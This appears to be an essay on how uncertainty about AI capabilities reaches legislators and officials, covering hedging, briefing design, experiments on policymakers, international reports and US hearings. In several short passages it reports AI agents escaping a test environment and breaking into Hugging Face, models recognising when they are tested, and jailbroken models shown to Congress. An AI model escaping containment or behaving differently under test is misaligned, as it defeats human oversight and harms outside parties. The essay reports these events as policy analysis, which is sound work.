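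Several of his other types are easy to find in arguments about AI. "Dueling certitudes" are exact, contradictory predictions that analysts reach from different assumptions. An example would be one forecaster announcing 2028 and another 2050 without either giving their definitions. "Wishful extrapolation" stretches a result beyond the conditions that produced it, such as from tidy software tests to all office work. In "conflating science and advocacy", the analyst settles on the conclusion before choosing the model.

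Manski attributes this more to incentives than to dishonesty, since science rewards strong findings and the public wants firm recommendations. He warns that people who learn to take unsupported numbers at face value may end up disregarding truth altogether. This fear is plausible, but it is his judgement and not a measured effect. Although the BBC experiment shows that honesty about uncertainty reduces trust only slightly, it doesn't show that false certainty does much harm.

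### The dispute over hedging

People who campaign for action on AI disagree about how certain they should sound. One side argues that short public messages should sound certain because little time is left and a great deal is at stake. In their view, hedged language doesn't produce urgent action, because politicians are used to speakers who sound sure and take researchers' careful phrasing as a reason to wait. They also argue that overstatement loses credibility only with technical experts, who don't make the laws, and that anyone who wants the caveats can find them in the longer documents.

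The other side replies that a confident prediction that fails will be used against every later warning. A legislator's staff do consult technical people, and so do companies that oppose the bill. Fischhoff makes the related point that when decision makers hide how weak the basis for a decision is, opponents may attack weaknesses the decision makers didn't know about.

The experiments partly support the campaigners. Readers in the IPCC studies took "very likely" to be weaker than the IPCC meant, so verbal hedging does weaken a strong warning. Fischhoff accepts that overstated claims can displace expert advice when it is too hesitant. But the IPCC studies also show that adding a number restores much of the intended strength, and van der Bles and colleagues found that a numerical range reduces trust only slightly. The results are therefore evidence against vague hedging, but they give no reason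 to omit the uncertainty.

At low probabilities, vague words make risks sound more likely than they are. The typical reader took "very unlikely" to mean a 33% chance. A campaigner who thinks there is a 5% chance of catastrophe might therefore cause more alarm by calling it "very unlikely" than by giving the number, but this would mislead people.

The results from national security professionals could help either side of the debate over restricting powerful AI models. Numbers made the professionals warier of risky actions, but officials disagree about whether the risky action is letting a company release such a model or passing a law that stops it. Numbers also made the professionals more eager to gather information, which campaigners who think time is short may see as delay. None of these experiments measured voting, and field experiments on legislators are a separate body of evidence.

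The claim about credibility has less evidence behind it than its supporters tend to assume, since none of these experiments followed an audience after a warning had failed. Fischhoff's best example is bird flu. In October 2005, he and his colleagues asked public health experts how likely the virus was to start spreading efficiently between people within three years. Most said around 10%. Technology experts at the same meeting gave higher figures, possibly because they had seen the health experts' worry and assumed the chance was high. The extensive press coverage didn't include the 10% figure. When no pandemic came, anyone who had seemed to imply 70% looked alarmist, while someone who had openly said 10% had nothing to explain. The example shows how people who give warnings could lose credibility, but it doesn't measure how much they lost.

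It also suggests a way out of the dispute, which is for advocates to argue firmly that a government should act now while saying openly that the disaster will probably not happen. The health experts had good reason to be worried at 10%, because they expected the disease to kill about 15% of those infected. If a million people caught it, 150,000 would die, and a one-in-ten chance of that is as bad on average as 15,000 certain deaths. The urgency comes from the size of the harm and the time needed to prepare, so advocates don't need to exaggerate the probability. Those who believe that catastrophe is more likely than not should give that number, with their reasons.

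### One claim rewritten

The sentence "AI will do weeks-long projects by 2027" leaves out the success rate and the kind of project. The date is also unclear, because "by 2027" could mean before the year begins or before it ends. The version below is for a minister's briefing and is based on METR's measurements up to May 2026. An adviser should use the newest figures available on the day.

> It is about as likely as not (35% to 65%) that by 31 December 2027 at least one AI system will complete, with 80% success, well-specified software tasks that take a skilled person two working weeks. The best system that METR, an independent testing organisation, had measured by May 2026 managed tasks of about three hours at that success rate. If one of METR's past growth rates continues, the best system at the end of 2027 will manage tasks of between three working days and eight weeks. We have low confidence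 in this judgement because it relies on one organisation's tests, which include few very long tasks, and because the growth rate has changed before. It does not cover work that depends on dealing with people or on untidy, open-ended problems. We would raise our estimate if a system reached 30 hours on the same measure by the end of June 2027, and lower it if none had reached 15 hours.

The opening sentence gives the event, date and probability together because readers are most likely to copy that sentence into their own summaries. ICD 203 likewise tells analysts to put the main message first. "Two working weeks" replaces "weeks-long" so that people can later agree on whether the event happened.

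The briefing uses the 80% horizon because its starting figure, 3.1 hours, is well within the range METR can measure reliably. The same system's 50% horizon was near or beyond the upper limit of that range.

The range comes from extending that 3.1 hours over the 602 days from 8 May 2026 to the end of 2027, assuming that horizons at 80% success grow as fast as those at 50%.

| Doubling time | Horizon at 80% success, end of 2027 |
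|---|---|
| 196 days | 26 hours |
| 131 days | 75 hours |
| Four months | 95 hours |
| 89 days | 337 hours |

In the paragraph, 26 hours becomes "three working days" and 337 hours becomes "eight weeks", because exact hours would suggest more precision than the method has. The claim also depends heavily on what "by 2027" means. If it meant before 1 January 2027, even the fastest trend would have reached only 20 hours, and the claim would almost certainly be false.

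To reach 80 hours in time, the horizon has to double about every 128 days. That is close to METR's 131-day trend and between its faster and slower trends, so a probability near 50% is reasonable. The limits of 35% and 65% are a judgement, and another adviser might move them by ten points. A range that wide discourages the minister from reading much into the midpoint. Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn about framing, since people react worse to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving. This range avoids that problem because the chance that the horizon won't reach 80 hours in time is also 35% to 65%.

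The briefing takes the phrase "about as likely as not" from the IPCC because the forecast falls within the IPCC's band for it. The numbers follow in brackets because readers can't be expected to know that band. Under the IPCC's rules, an author with low confidence wouldn't give a likelihood at all. The briefing gives one anyway because the minister has to decide something and will otherwise come up with a number privately, with less thought. The briefing states its confidence in a separate sentence, as ICD 203 requires, and gives reasons because "low" alone wouldn't tell the minister what was wrong with the evidence. The sentence about people and open-ended problems is there to stop readers from applying the forecast to every office job.

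Both ICD 203 and the UK Government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* ask analysts to name, where appropriate, the signs that would change a judgement. The best system would be at about 30 hours by the end of June 2027 if it were on pace to reach 80 hours by December, and at about 14 hours if it followed METR's slowest trend. Whoever is responsible for the briefing that summer can compare the latest measurement with those two numbers and revise the briefing without redoing the analysis.

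## How legislators and officials respond

A carefully worded briefing helps only if policymakers read it, take in the uncertainty and can act on what they learn. Researchers have tested parts of this process on real legislators, mayors and government officials. One large experiment was about AI, but it measured attention rather than understanding. The evidence on the later steps comes from other topics, such as veterans' benefits and school meals.

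### Getting a legislator's attention

In late 2021, the political scientists Schiff and Schiff and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices to invite them to a webinar (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, 2023). Some offices, chosen at random, received a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition. Others received neutral facts about AI with a fact sheet. A comparison group received only background on the think tank and a link to its website. Each type of email came in two versions, one about economic and technological competition and one about ethics.

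Offices engaged 28% more with the email containing expert information than with the comparison email, and 34% more with the one containing a story. Schiff and Schiff regard the expert information and the story as equally effective. The ethical version did as well as the economic one.

"Engagement" meant clicking a link to further material, or registering for or attending the webinar. An assistant may have clicked the link, and a click doesn't show that anyone read or understood the page. The percentages are also relative, so if 50 in every 1,000 offices had engaged with the comparison email, 64 would have engaged with the factual email and 67 with the story email.

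In a later article for a general audience, Schiff and Schiff wrote that narratives were "at least as persuasive as expert information". The experiment can't show this, because it didn't measure the legislators' beliefs before or after. It does suggest that an adviser can open with a real case without losing readers, and then give the measurement and its uncertainty.

The same emails might get less engagement today, because offices engaged more in states that had not yet passed laws on AI, and many states have since passed some. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions also engaged more, so advisers who rely on email may mostly reach the offices that least need their help.

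### How well informed officials feel

In two surveys of local US officials, 52% felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI and 30% felt adequately informed. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports the surveys, which covered 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. The officials still had opinions about AI, which changed quickly.

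| Local officials who | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Want government to regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Want this, among Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Want this, among Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| Expect AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative | 35% | 55% |
| Expect it to be positive | 37% | 22% |

Hatz and colleagues can't rule out that events other than ChatGPT caused the change. They also found that officials were much surer about some effects of AI than others. While 83% expected it to increase surveillance, about a quarter answered "don't know" when asked how it would affect international conflict.

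These officials had less reason than a member of Congress to study AI, since 57% thought they were unlikely to have to make decisions about it in the next few years. The figures are also more than three years old, so an adviser shouldn't quote them to describe policymakers today. Opinions changed quickly between 2022 and 2023, which is a reason to expect that they have changed again.

### How AI becomes partisan

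*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports the results of a survey on AI that 7,355 state legislators were invited to answer in December 2021. Only 129 did, or about 2%, and they were probably more interested in AI than most legislators. Of these, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. But two thirds of the Democrats preferred formal regulation, compared with 38% of the Republicans. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less supportive of building up the government's own expertise in AI. The party comparisons are based on about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans.

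Jacobson and colleagues also studied how four AI laws passed. A 2019 Idaho bill covered software that assesses the risk of releasing defendants before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, which opponents disputed. Supporters then argued that nobody could see how the software weighted each factor. They dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias but kept the requirement to open it to public inspection, and the bill passed unanimously. A 2021 Colorado bill on racial discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote.

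Advisers on AI capabilities may find the Idaho case encouraging, because legislators from both parties accepted a lack of knowledge as a reason to act. But a vague problem is easier to agree on than to write rules for. Jacobson and colleagues acknowledge that vagueness may make a law harder to carry out, and they think the parties have found it harder to agree since 2022.

Legislators' preferred sources of advice also differ by party. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did, while Democrats gave more weight to the federal government and international bodies. The two parties ranked academics about equally on specific questions about AI's social effects or its role in economic competition. In 2022, six academics supported a Colorado bill on facial recognition, and it won more Republican votes than the insurance bill had. The academics may have helped, but only two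 witnesses spoke against the facial recognition bill, whereas 14 insurance and business witnesses had opposed the insurance bill or asked for major changes.

A sender's identity can affect how staff read a message for reasons unrelated to expertise. Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2019), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, found that senior congressional aides saw letters from businesses as more representative of their constituents' opinions than letters from ordinary constituents. An office could therefore treat an AI company's letter as both technical evidence and a sign of what voters want.

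*How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reports that when setting priorities, state legislators respond to national politicians and, more strongly, to politically engaged partisans in their own states. If the parties in Washington divide over AI, an adviser in a state capital may soon face the same division.

### Fifteen minutes with a legislator

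Short briefings can change what legislators do. For his dissertation, *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) worked as an unpaid intern for a group of state legislators interested in veterans' affairs. He met 76 legislators and briefed each on four bills chosen at random from a list of 16. Each briefing included a one-page summary of what the bill would change and cost, and discussing all four took about 15 minutes.

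Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills he had briefed them on and 8.1% of the others, or about one extra cosponsor for every 19 times he briefed a legislator on a bill. The effect was similar for bills that reached a floor debate, where every legislator would have heard of them, so the briefings probably did more than make legislators aware that a bill existed.

In his briefings, Zelizer pointed out a serious drafting error in one bill. About 76% of the legislators he had briefed on the bill voted for it, compared with about 93% of those he hadn't. The sponsor had corrected the error before the vote, so some of the briefed legislators may have been acting on outdated information. This is weak evidence, because Zelizer had briefed only about 19 legislators on that bill and singled it out for analysis afterwards.

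Advisers on AI should worry more about outdated advice than advisers on veterans' benefits should, because a model's measured abilities can change within months, and so can the measurement itself. An adviser who warned a committee about a test result in January would need to go back in March if the testers had corrected it.

The briefings mostly affected legislators who were already inclined to support a bill, judging by how often they had cosponsored its sponsor's other bills. They made hardly any difference to legislators with little history of supporting the sponsor. Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, warns that better information can therefore increase polarization.

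Opponents may still have read the evidence fairly. Suppose legislators sign a bill when their support reaches 70 out of 100, and a briefing raises everyone's support by ten points. A legislator who starts at 65 will sign and one who starts at 30 won't, though both learned equally from the briefing. A study that counts only signatures would miss the second legislator's ten-point shift.

In a separate experiment, Zelizer had a bipartisan group of new legislators discuss randomly chosen bills. Cosponsorship rose most among legislators outside the sponsor's party, and he isn't sure why. If the result holds elsewhere, an adviser who wants bipartisan support might do better to brief members of both parties together than one by one.

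Veterans' bills were unusually easy subjects for a briefing because they were popular and none of the 737 groups registered to lobby the legislature represented veterans. The legislators were also part-time and had few staff. AI bills attract well-funded lobbying on several sides, and Zelizer doubts that a one-page summary would change a US senator's position on a prominent issue such as Obamacare. His results probably apply best to minor technical bills on AI in legislatures with few staff, and least to a bill that would let the government block a model.

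### Cues from colleagues

Most of the legislators Zelizer studied shared an office suite with a colleague, and their assistants worked in the same room. He combined his results with those of a repeat experiment a year later and found that a briefing affected the officemate nearly 80% as much as the legislator he had briefed. He later estimated about 60% in an interview with Grossmann (2022), published in *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*. Political scientists call this cue-taking, which means deciding how to vote by looking to someone who knows more.

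Legislators took cues on bills that reached the floor but not on those that failed in committee, which suggests that they look for guidance when they have to vote. Christian Fong found a similar pattern in Congress by studying members who joined a committee mid-session, when little else was changing. Colleagues who had often cosponsored a new committee member's bills then voted with that member about four more times over the session on the committee's subjects. They already agreed 73% of the time, which left little room for an increase.

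Cue-taking probably matters for AI, because few legislators can judge a technical claim themselves. An adviser with time for only one meeting might choose a committee member whom others trust. Zelizer expects less cue-taking on prominent issues, where legislators are better informed. AI is now prominent, but a legislator who reads about it every day may still not know how often a model fails.

Information about uncertainty can also be lost when legislators take cues from colleagues. Zelizer couldn't tell what the officemates passed on, and some may simply have copied a colleague's signature. A signature shows the signer's position, but not whether they were 55% or 95% sure. A legislator who votes based on a signature could make the same choice as a well-informed colleague without hearing that the evidence was thin.

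### What officials do with a range

A rational reader should change their mind more for a precise result than for a vague one. The usual formula for how far to move is

k = V / (V + S)

When a new test result arrives, an official should move part of the way from their existing belief towards it. That share is the variance of the belief divided by the sum of the variances of the belief and the result, where variance is the square of the standard error. Suppose an official expects a model to complete 40% of a set of tasks, with a standard error of ten percentage points, and a test then gives 70%. If the test also has a standard error of ten points, the share is 0.5 and the official should move to 55%. If the test's standard error is 30 points, the share is 100 / (100 + 900), or 0.1, and the official should move only to 43%. Someone who ignores the test's error would move equally far in both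 cases.

*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) tested for this at the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. The 400 participants included about 84 policymakers, mostly from government agencies and ministries. The rest were researchers and people who run aid programmes. Participants estimated how likely each possible effect of a school programme was, saw two hypothetical study results with narrow ranges, wide ranges or none, and then estimated the likelihoods again.

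Participants appeared to pay too little attention to the ranges, though the effect was significant in only some of the tests. There was stronger evidence that they changed their estimates more in response to good news than to bad. Vivalt and Coville calculated that a typical participant with these habits who read six new studies would expect the programme to work about 9% better than the evidence justified. Their 95% range would be 2.2 percentage points wide instead of 3.2, or 31% too narrow.

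The policymakers Vivalt and Coville studied expected larger effects than the researchers did and were more certain of them, although they knew less about the programmes. This gives some reason to doubt that the 30% of local officials who told Hatz and colleagues they felt adequately informed about AI really were. But Vivalt and Coville didn't find that policymakers handled new evidence significantly worse than researchers, so advisers with doctorates can't assume that they avoid the same mistakes.

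The participants did respond to uncertainty in another part of the experiment, where they divided real money between cash payments to families, school meals and further research, knowing that the organisers would carry out one person's choice. Those who saw wide ranges for the cash payments allocated 8.4 percentage points less of the money to them and 5.7 points more to research. In an earlier experiment, numbers also made the national security professionals more willing to gather information. A range may therefore influence what officials do even if they don't revise their beliefs correctly in response to it.

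It may help to say how much data a result is based on. In a follow-up, Vivalt and Coville asked online workers how much they would pay for studies of different precision. The workers paid more for a 99% confidence interval than for a 95% interval that contained the same information, so many of them evidently misunderstood intervals. They responded more sensibly to sample sizes. This doesn't show that giving sample sizes works on policymakers, but an adviser could easily try it. For example, an adviser who gives the range for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon could add that METR had timed people on only five tasks of eight hours or more.

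In *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021), 764 Brazilian mayors and other municipal officials estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores, and many then saw the result of one real study. They revised their estimates more for large studies than for small ones, though probably less than they should have. It made no difference whether the study came from the United States or from a poorer country whose conditions might be closer to Brazil's. If officials treat AI results in the same way, a warning that the tests used tidy software tasks may not stop them from applying the figures to a benefits office. An adviser would do better to say whether the result implies anything for that office and, if so, what.

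### Motivated reading

People sometimes accept evidence that suits them and look for faults in evidence that doesn't. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. Observers find it hard to identify, because someone who already had strong evidence for their view should also change their mind only a little.

The two experiments on beliefs found different amounts of bias. Vivalt and Coville's participants favoured good news, but Hjort and colleagues found no such pattern, and little sign that their officials interpreted results to fit what they already thought. A quarter of the officials didn't change their estimates at all. Hjort and colleagues warn that their tests weren't very precise and could have missed a moderate bias.

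Neither experiment used a subject on which the participants' parties had fought an election. Legislators who have already voted on an AI bill have more at stake in a new test result. It is also unclear which results they would welcome. A higher score might please a minister who hopes for economic growth and alarm one who fears unemployment, and either could exaggerate it. An adviser can reduce the problem by asking officials before a test what result would change their minds, because a result is harder to dismiss once they have said it would matter.

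### From belief to policy

Changing an official's beliefs is useful only if the official can act on them. In their second experiment, Hjort and colleagues worked with 1,818 Brazilian mayors at a convention and invited about half of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on studies showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. About 38% of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32% of municipalities in the uninvited group were sending such letters. Attending the session raised the likelihood of sending them by ten percentage points, which works out to about four extra municipalities for every 100 mayors invited.

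This is impressive for a single talk, but few decisions about AI are as easy. The reminder letters were cheap and had worked in several studies, and a mayor could order them without asking a legislature. An official deciding how to buy an AI tool for one department may be in a similar position. But a legislator who learns that a model might help someone build a weapon has no cheap remedy that has worked in several trials.

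None of these experiments tested how legislators respond to a statement of uncertainty about AI capabilities. Researchers could test this by combining two of the existing methods. They could ask legislators to estimate the longest software task the best AI system can complete half the time, then show some of them "12 hours" and others "12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66". Asking the question again would show whether the range affected their beliefs, and tracking which bills they cosponsored would show whether it affected their actions. By the usual statistical standards, a study using a single bill would require about 1,000 legislators to detect an effect as large as Zelizer's. Congress has 535, so researchers would probably need to use several bills or include state legislatures.

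## Reports, hearings and closed briefings

Policymakers mostly hear about AI capabilities through long reports, public hearings and private briefings. A report can go through months of checking, but it may be out of date by the time a minister reads it. A witness at a hearing can give last week's figures but may have only two minutes to explain them. Speakers at a private briefing can be franker, but nobody outside the room can correct their mistakes.

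### The International AI Safety Report

Governments started the International AI Safety Report after their 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, to get a shared account of the science. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio chairs a writing team of more than 30 people. Outside specialists review the early drafts, and a full draft then goes to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and a panel of experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The published list of those countries includes China but not the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based.

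The company reviewers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products the report assesses. Bengio and colleagues state that the writers had full discretion over the content and used reviewers' feedback "where appropriate". The list of reviewers shows who commented, but not what they asked for or which requests the writers accepted. According to a disclaimer, the report doesn't necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor, including Bengio, so an official shouldn't quote a sentence from it as the opinion of a hundred experts.

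Each section of the report has a part on "evidence gaps", which Bengio and colleagues intend as a guide for future research. A legislator's staff could also use these parts as a list of questions that no witness can yet answer with confidence. For example, the executive summary says that systematic data on the prevalence of AI-assisted fraud and blackmail remain limited, and that it is hard to assess how far practical obstacles still hold back people who want to make biological weapons. If a witness gives a precise figure for either, staff should ask where it came from.

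The 2026 International AI Safety Report covers only risks from the most capable systems, partly because scientists understand these risks least. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition included. A reader who mistook the report for a survey of all AI risks could wrongly conclude that the omitted ones had become less important.

The report also makes no specific policy recommendations. This probably makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to nominate experts to the same panel, and it gives the writers less reason to fit the evidence to a conclusion. But a minister who finishes the report has to ask someone else what to do, and companies and campaigners are usually the most ready to answer.

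### Three months later

The report by Bengio and colleagues came out in February and used evidence published before December 2025. It gave half an hour as the length of programming task that AI could complete with 80% success. By 8 May, METR's chart included a model that managed 3 hours 6 minutes, about six times as long. At the report's pace of one doubling every seven months, that increase would have taken about 18 months. METR had changed its set of tasks in January, which may explain part of the difference, but a minister who used the February figure in June would still have been relying on a badly outdated number.

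Future editions could print the date of measurement and the recent rate of change beside each capability figure. That would warn readers that the figure was going out of date, but it wouldn't have solved the problem here, because a reader who extrapolated from the half-hour figure at the seven-month pace would have expected about an hour at most by May.

Broader statements can also become misleading over time. The executive summary states that current systems "lack the capabilities" to pose a risk of loss of control. In July, OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The statement may still be correct, because Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation with no clear path to regaining it. But a legislator who read the summary in August without knowing that definition would probably have found it misleading. The report's warning that models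 increasingly recognise tests has held up better, since METR observed the same thing in GPT-5.6 Sol in June. An adviser can reasonably use the report to explain why the evidence is weak, and get current numbers from the testers.

### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) came out in July. The UN presented it as the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI, although Bengio's other report had already had two editions. Two other panel members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, are senior advisers to that report, so the two documents aren't independent of each other.

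The panel's mandate is to record scientific disagreement as well as consensus. A disclaimer describes the members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "not unanimous", and no member has to endorse every point. The disclaimer doesn't identify the points they disagreed on.

The report presents conflicting evidence on how AI affects workers. Employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The panel treats the difference as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. That is plausible, but the studies may also differ in which workers they counted and how. Reporting both results is still more useful than averaging them.

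The executive summary has no ratings of evidence, agreement or confidence like those that climate scientists use. It relies instead on words such as "may" and "could", which it applies to very different kinds of claim. It uses "may" for something researchers have tried to measure, when it says that AI "may have reduced workloads by roughly 60%" in some literature searches. It also uses the word for a judgement about the future, that the gap between AI's capabilities and the management of its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The summary is more careful about the growth in task length, attributing a doubling time of four to seven months to one study of "certain software tasks".

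### How "cannot guarantee" reached the headlines

The panel's United Nations (2026) press release quotes Bengio as saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI won't cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities increase. The executive summary has no such sentence. The quotation quickly appeared in news coverage, including *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, and Shein's (2026) *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* on the technology site eWeek.

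| Text | Who makes the claim | The claim |
|---|---|---|
| Executive summary | The panel | There is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey instructions, and poor risk management may lead to catastrophe |
| Press release, 1 July | Bengio | Science can't currently guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable |
| The Straits Times, opening | The panel | There are no guarantees that AI won't cause catastrophic harm |
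| Shein, opening | The panel's assessment | Nobody can currently guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm |

The Straits Times' opening sentence leaves out "currently" and the reference to increasing capabilities, so a remark about future systems reads like one about AI in general. The article gives the full quotation a few paragraphs later. Shein kept "currently" but called the remark the assessment's "startling conclusion". Shein also dated the report 6 July, the day governments met in Geneva to discuss it.

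Both headlines have a basis in the executive summary, which warns of catastrophic outcomes, and the press release supplied the dramatic line. The panel's own web page, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, gives a different "central warning", which is that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's capabilities.

A minister can learn little about likelihood even from the original sentence. "Cannot guarantee" would be true whether the chance of catastrophe were one in a million or one in two. If the co-chairs think nobody can estimate the chance, saying so would have been more informative.

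Coverage also omitted the limits of the finding about task length. The Straits Times reported that AI's "task complexity" was doubling every four to seven months, without mentioning that the finding concerned software tasks and came from a single study. Shein wrote about the length of tasks in general. Shein also wrote that the panel may document only scientific consensus, which leaves out the half of its mandate that concerns disagreement.

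### Congress in public and in private

In April 2026, a subcommittee of the US House Oversight Committee held a roundtable with AI executives, academics and companies that use AI. AP reported that members raised subjects including pornographic deepfakes, federal workers' use of chatbots, military decisions and energy use. Representative Eli Crane asked whether anyone on the panel thought that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us", then urged the government to fund AI safety research seriously. These statements are consistent if he thinks the danger is small but worth reducing. Crane could have checked by asking whether Atkinson thought the chance was nearer one in ten or one in ten thousand.

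Members of Congress have used the race with China to argue for opposite policies. At a Senate hearing in June, lawmakers from both parties warned that America could lose its lead unless it strengthened safeguards, according to IANS's *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing* (2026). By the end of September, several Republican senators were citing the same race as a reason for AI companies to keep innovating. A witness who says China is close behind should therefore explain how the gap was measured and how a safety rule would affect it.

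Companies often brief Congress in private. OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee in separate classified sessions on their new models and the implications for cybersecurity, A News reported, citing Axios. In July, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman planned to brief officials and lawmakers on the next generation of models (Claims Journal's *OpenAI’s Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026)). Policymakers can learn from such briefings about models that no outside witness has seen, but for the same reason nobody else in the room can challenge the company's account.

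On 30 September, Senator Josh Hawley chaired a hearing on attacks by AI agents. The witnesses, who testified under oath, included Chris Painter of METR and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI declined to attend. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday and had held "dozens of meetings in recent weeks" with members of both parties. Short notice is a fair excuse, but the public record now contains what outsiders said about OpenAI's agents and not what OpenAI told members in those meetings.

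Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg, who work on AI policy and have both testified to Congress, want the Senate to do its work on AI in public. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026), they criticise the nine private "AI Insight Forums" that Senator Chuck Schumer organised in 2023. The Senate never released a comprehensive record of the forums, so neither the press nor the public could assess the executives' claims. Hickok and Rotenberg also argue that the secrecy helped to stall legislation. This is harder to show, because Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations, and the public hearings of 2026 had not produced a federal law by December either.

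Some secrecy is reasonable, because a public session on an unrepaired weakness in a power grid could help attackers. In September, Schumer asked for a classified briefing for all senators on AI testing, chips and cyberattacks (The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*). A committee could hold such a briefing and still publish the list of speakers and the claims that aren't sensitive, such as a success rate and the number of attempts it was based on.

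In December, lawmakers questioned Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, first in private and then in public. House members also questioned Nvidia's top lawyer separately, and some thought his account differed from Huang's, according to Scripps News' *Nvidia CEO Huang grilled over security risks involving China and advanced chips*. The questioning was about chips and China rather than what AI can do, but committees could use the same method with AI companies. For example, they could ask a developer's chief executive and its head of testing the same question about a model on different days.

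### What a demonstration shows

Members of the Homeland Security Committee also watched a demonstration of "jailbroken" AI models, altered to bypass their safeguards. The demonstration covered scenarios such as school shootings and bombings. Representative August Pfluger said afterwards that what he had seen after "just a short amount of time typing in questions" was "very scary".

A demonstration like this proves that something is possible. If a company had told the committee that nobody could get past its model's safeguards, getting past them once would refute the claim. Members can also follow a demonstration without any technical knowledge, whereas a time-horizon chart requires some.

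A demonstration of a safeguard failing doesn't show how often it fails, and what a committee can infer depends heavily on how the presenter chose the example. Suppose a committee thinks it equally likely that a safeguard fails 2% of the time or 50% of the time. A member makes up a question on the spot, and the safeguard fails. The committee should now be about 96% sure that the failure rate is 50%. If the presenter had instead tried 100 questions the night before and showed only one that made the safeguard fail, the demonstration would look the same to the audience. But the committee should then be only 54% sure, because even a safeguard that fails 2% of the time has an 87% chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts.

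Committee members watching a demonstration of an altered AI model can't tell who else could repeat it. Typing the questions may be easy, but altering the model may have taken a specialist weeks. Members also can't judge whether the model's instructions for a bomb would work, or whether a search engine would have given the same ones. An independent expert could check both and report to the committee in private.

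The appropriate response also depends on whether the model's weights are public. A developer can still tighten safeguards on a proprietary model it runs itself. Once it has published a model's weights, however, it can do almost nothing to prevent misuse of the copies, according to the United Nations report. If the committee saw an altered open-weight model, a law requiring better safeguards on commercial chatbots would not have prevented what it saw.

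A demonstration in which a safeguard holds proves even less than one in which it fails, just as a model's failure on a test doesn't prove that it lacks the ability. Committees should treat a company's demonstration of safety with at least as much caution as a campaigner's demonstration of danger.

### "Maybe a year"

On 16 September, Senator Bernie Sanders held an hour-long private briefing on what he called the "extraordinary dangers" of AI. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, named the speakers in advance: Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner whose research underlies today's neural networks; Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group; and Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, pointed out that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta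 was due to speak. Sanders had invited both parties, but John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican who came.

When asked how long Congress had to put safeguards in place, Hinton said, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year." NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026) places the remark in the briefing, while HuffPost Greece's *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (2026) places it in comments to reporters afterwards. The two accounts can't be checked against a transcript because, as HuffPost Greece notes, the event was a briefing and not a formal hearing, so there was no official record or sworn testimony.

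Hinton gave reporters a deadline for legislation and said that many researchers now expect superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people, in "only a few years". SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026) reports the deadline correctly in the article itself, but its Korean headline turns it into a warning that without safeguards, people will probably lose control within a year.

After hearing Hinton, Senator Elizabeth Warren said that people had only a few minutes left to gain meaningful control over AI agents. She can't have meant this literally, but a colleague who relied on her statement would hear more urgency than Hinton had expressed, and would not hear his "maybe".

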